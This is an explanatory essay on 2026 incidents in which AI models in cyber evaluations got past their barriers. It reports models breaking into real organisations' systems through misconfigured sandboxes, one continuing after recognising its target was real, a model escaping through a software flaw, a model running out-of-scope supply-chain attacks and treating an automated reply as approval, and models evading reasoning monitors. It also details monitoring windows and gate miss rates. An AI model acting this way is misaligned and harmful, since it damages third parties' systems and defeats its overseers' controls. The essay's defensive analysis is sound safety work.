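In 2026, several organisations found gaps in barriers they relied on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, and the prompt told the models they had none. But Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment had misunderstood each other, and the machines could reach the internet. In six runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

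Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers to measure what the models could do without them. This made the isolation of the machines far more important, but neither company had checked it carefully enough. The sentence in the prompt also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But one of the three models continued its attack even after recognising that its target was real.

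The failures were rare enough for ordinary checks to miss them. Anthropic found the six affected runs by reviewing 141,006, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had roughly a 65% chance of missing all six. The earliest incident happened in April, three months before the review, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review found the first signs of trouble. It said it would expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also thought that a prompt stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the internet access. Such a prompt might help, but the model can still act against it.

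OpenAI had also assumed that its test environment was isolated. In July its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, whose staff then had trouble getting commercial models to analyse the logs. In this case the barrier existed but was flawed, so checking the settings would not have been enough to prevent the escape.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment work and containment: the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first pause in development over safety.

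OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

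Under this monitoring, an agent can keep acting for an hour if the alert and the review each take the full 30 minutes. That may be quick enough to stop a long attack, but it is far too slow to stop a payment. A gate, by contrast, has to decide before each action, so it delays every harmless one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had no such barrier. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it says it deliberately gave agents internet access during its cyber tests, with the developers' classifiers switched off. It apparently relied on the agents to keep to their task. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 October AISI published an account of the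 security changes it had made to its testing and the work that remained.

Before each run, a tester can try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment. This check would reveal an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, but not an unknown flaw. To guard against unknown flaws, the tester needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first, and someone watching the network while the test runs.

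### A new model behind an old limit

Companies replace their models every few months, and a limit that suited one model may not suit the next. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulation where agents were assigned a security test. It counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the test's scope. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

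The test ran entirely in a simulation, so no real system was at risk, and the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity were switched off. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often the released product attacks anyone.

Clearer instructions and requests for permission didn't fully solve the problem. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask before acting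 therefore offers little protection unless someone reads its requests.

Suppose a company had put a gate around Sol that missed 5% of such attacks, and each run contained at most one. At the rate in AISI's simulation, an attack would get past the gate in about 0.3% of runs. If the company replaced Sol with Astra, this would rise to about 1.5%, even though the gate still missed 5% of attacks. The gate's miss rate could also rise, because the company had calibrated it on Sol's violations, and Astra's might look different.

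A different test can reverse the ranking of the same models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results may be right, because a model can violate restrictions less often on average while violating one kind more often. A buyer worried about attacks on outside software would learn more from AISI's result than from OpenAI's overall result.

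Monitoring can also become less reliable with a new model. Some of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors, although the evidence came mostly from tests in which researchers had told the models to try. In September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

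Longer tasks can expose failures that short tests miss, because a persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned. Starting with a small group limited the harm from these failures, but it could not have revealed failures that appear only with many more users.

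A barrier that stopped an older model may also fail against a more capable one. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of its target, so someone who had tested the network only with Sol could have concluded that it was secure. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Eleven successes out of 11 show, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate under those conditions is at least 76%.

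Real companies may be harder to attack than the test network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network and one standard Windows protection was disabled. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, so even specialists trying to build a hardened network had left open a route they didn't know about.

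A company that changes its model should therefore treat the guardrail as untested. It can collect violations by the new model, choose the threshold again and repeat the paired runs with and without the gate. New kinds of failure are hard to find because no labelled examples of them exist yet, and AISI calls finding them "an urgent and open technical question". The daily transfer cap needs no new threshold, because the $500 limit doesn't depend on which model proposes the payment. But a more capable assistant might find a new route to the bank, so the company would still have to check that every payment goes through the gate.
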